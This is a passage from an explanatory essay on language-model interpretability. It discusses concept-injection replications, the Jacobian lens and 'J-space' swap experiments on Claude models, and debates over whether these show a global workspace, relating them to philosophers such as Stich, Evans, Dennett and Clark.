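Replications have confirmed part of this result. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami and colleagues (2025) also got a success rate of about 20 per cent, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. However, the model's performance collapsed when they changed the task, for instance by asking it to choose the concept from a list. It was much better at judging the strength of an injection, with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-weight models could often detect that something was unusual but could not identify the concept. The models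 then tended to name common, concrete things, such as an apple.

Concept injection is therefore evidence that models can sometimes report some of their internal states, and that a model may detect a disturbance without having access to its content. It provides little evidence about reasoning, because the models only had to detect the concept and name it. Like other interventions, it also creates activations that might never occur in normal use.

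### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies access by drawing on a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors working in parallel, and information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared "global workspace" that the other processors can read from. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness. Whether it involves any subjective experience is a separate question, which the study leaves open.

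The researchers first looked for the directions that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation vector in that layer and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in one affects the other. The average covers 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to a single context. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the last layer into word scores gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. The "J-space" contains whatever one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations.

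Researchers can use the lens to read which words a layer makes the network more likely to produce, and to swap one word for another. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" a strength of 0.5, and their directions are at right angles, the swap gives "spider" a strength of 0.5 and "ant" a strength of 3, and leaves the rest of the layer's vector unchanged.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. Swapping it for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". This is not very surprising, because the method picks out directions by their effects on what the model says. Results on reasoning are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. "Spider" appears in the lens, though in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6.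 Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it represents the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

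Gurnee and colleagues also obtained directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each one into the part in the J-space and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part worked in Sonnet 4.5. A swap counted as a success for reports if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and for reasoning if the new answer was the most likely one.

| What the researchers swapped | Report | Reasoning |
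|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held constant | 0% | 6% |

The remainder carries most of each concept's variation, about 93 per cent in the report experiment, but has much less effect. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, nearly all of its effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the same part of a representation makes a concept available for both report and reasoning.

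### The same information with and without access

The most useful experiments for Stich's distinction compare tasks that need the same information. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task, so reading the lens would not have shown in which tasks the model used it.

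In another experiment, the information was sometimes absent from the lens. A model that continues a passage with fixed line widths must track how many characters are in each line. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

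The count behaves like a subdoxastic state in the first task and more like a belief in the others. This difference also resembles the change from knowledge "in the system" to knowledge "to the system", although it happens within one prompt and without new learning. Abrahamsen's account, in which a new process makes flexible use of old knowledge, may fit this better than permanent redescription. However, the swaps don't establish that the count in the lens comes from the one used for line breaks, since the model might count again when asked.

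A further experiment comes close to testing Evans's generality constraint. The researchers swapped one country for another in prompts about its capital, language and continent. If the model has a single idea of France that all these questions use, one swap should change every answer. They tested countries, months, animals and number words, using sixteen kinds of question. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the models meet the constraint much better for some concepts than for others, or the lens finds some concepts better than others.

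Number words do sometimes appear, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top lens readings were 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A model may therefore have access to the results of its steps even if it has no access to how it carries out a step, as with 36 + 59.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. According to the paper, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts but struggled with complex internal reasoning. In its own summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

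A training experiment provides another kind of evidence that the states available for report also guide reasoning. The team trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding words from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

### Responses to the workspace claim

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space can hold about 25 words. Later analyses suggested that these words express only about six separate ideas. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, and activity then sustains itself through loops between brain areas. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, and the evidence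 that information enters the J-space suddenly is still incomplete.

They also distinguish global availability from self-monitoring, the ability to represent one's own knowledge and errors. There is less evidence for self-monitoring. One sign of it is that "damn" appeared in the lens after a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI systems, accept that some representations are specially accessible. They are less sure that these belong to a single workspace. Different mechanisms might make different concepts accessible, some useful for arithmetic and others for fiction, with little influence on one another. The lens would still group them together, because it selects directions by their effects on words. Butlin and colleagues would find the case for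 a single workspace stronger if researchers could identify mechanisms that handle all the accessible representations and no others.

The basic lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has separate directions for "dog" and "Dog", but none for a concept that takes several tokens, as "sheepdog" may, so it can count one concept several times or miss accessible concepts. This limits what the results can contribute to Dennett's debate with Clark and Karmiloff-Smith. A store of unspoken words that guides reasoning is close to what Dennett described, but a tool that detects only words can't show that concepts without words are inaccessible.

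The study's main results come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. The swaps are less vulnerable to the non-linear representation dilemma than a trained alignment map, because nobody trained the lens to make them succeed. They often fail, however, so some reasoning may take other routes.

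### Networks with no means of report

Most of these tests don't apply to an image classifier. The digit network can output only digits, and it never receives questions. InceptionV1's curve detectors help it recognise many categories, but classification is its only task, so no one can check whether the information about curves is available for another task, as the researchers did with Spanish and line lengths.

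Clark and Karmiloff-Smith asked whether a network needs only an extra mechanism that generates labels for its implicit knowledge. We could easily add a probe that prints "vertical edge" whenever the digit network's unit for vertical edges is active. The rest of the network would work exactly as before, and no part of it could read the label. A label helps only a system that can use it later, and here only the person reading the printout can do that.

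A network's inability to speak doesn't by itself rule out access to what it represents. Animals and babies can't give verbal reports either, so psychologists look for flexible behaviour, such as using what was learned in one situation to solve a different problem. A polar bear might pass such a test for some of what it knows about snow. Researchers can't run the test on a classifier with fixed weights and only one task.
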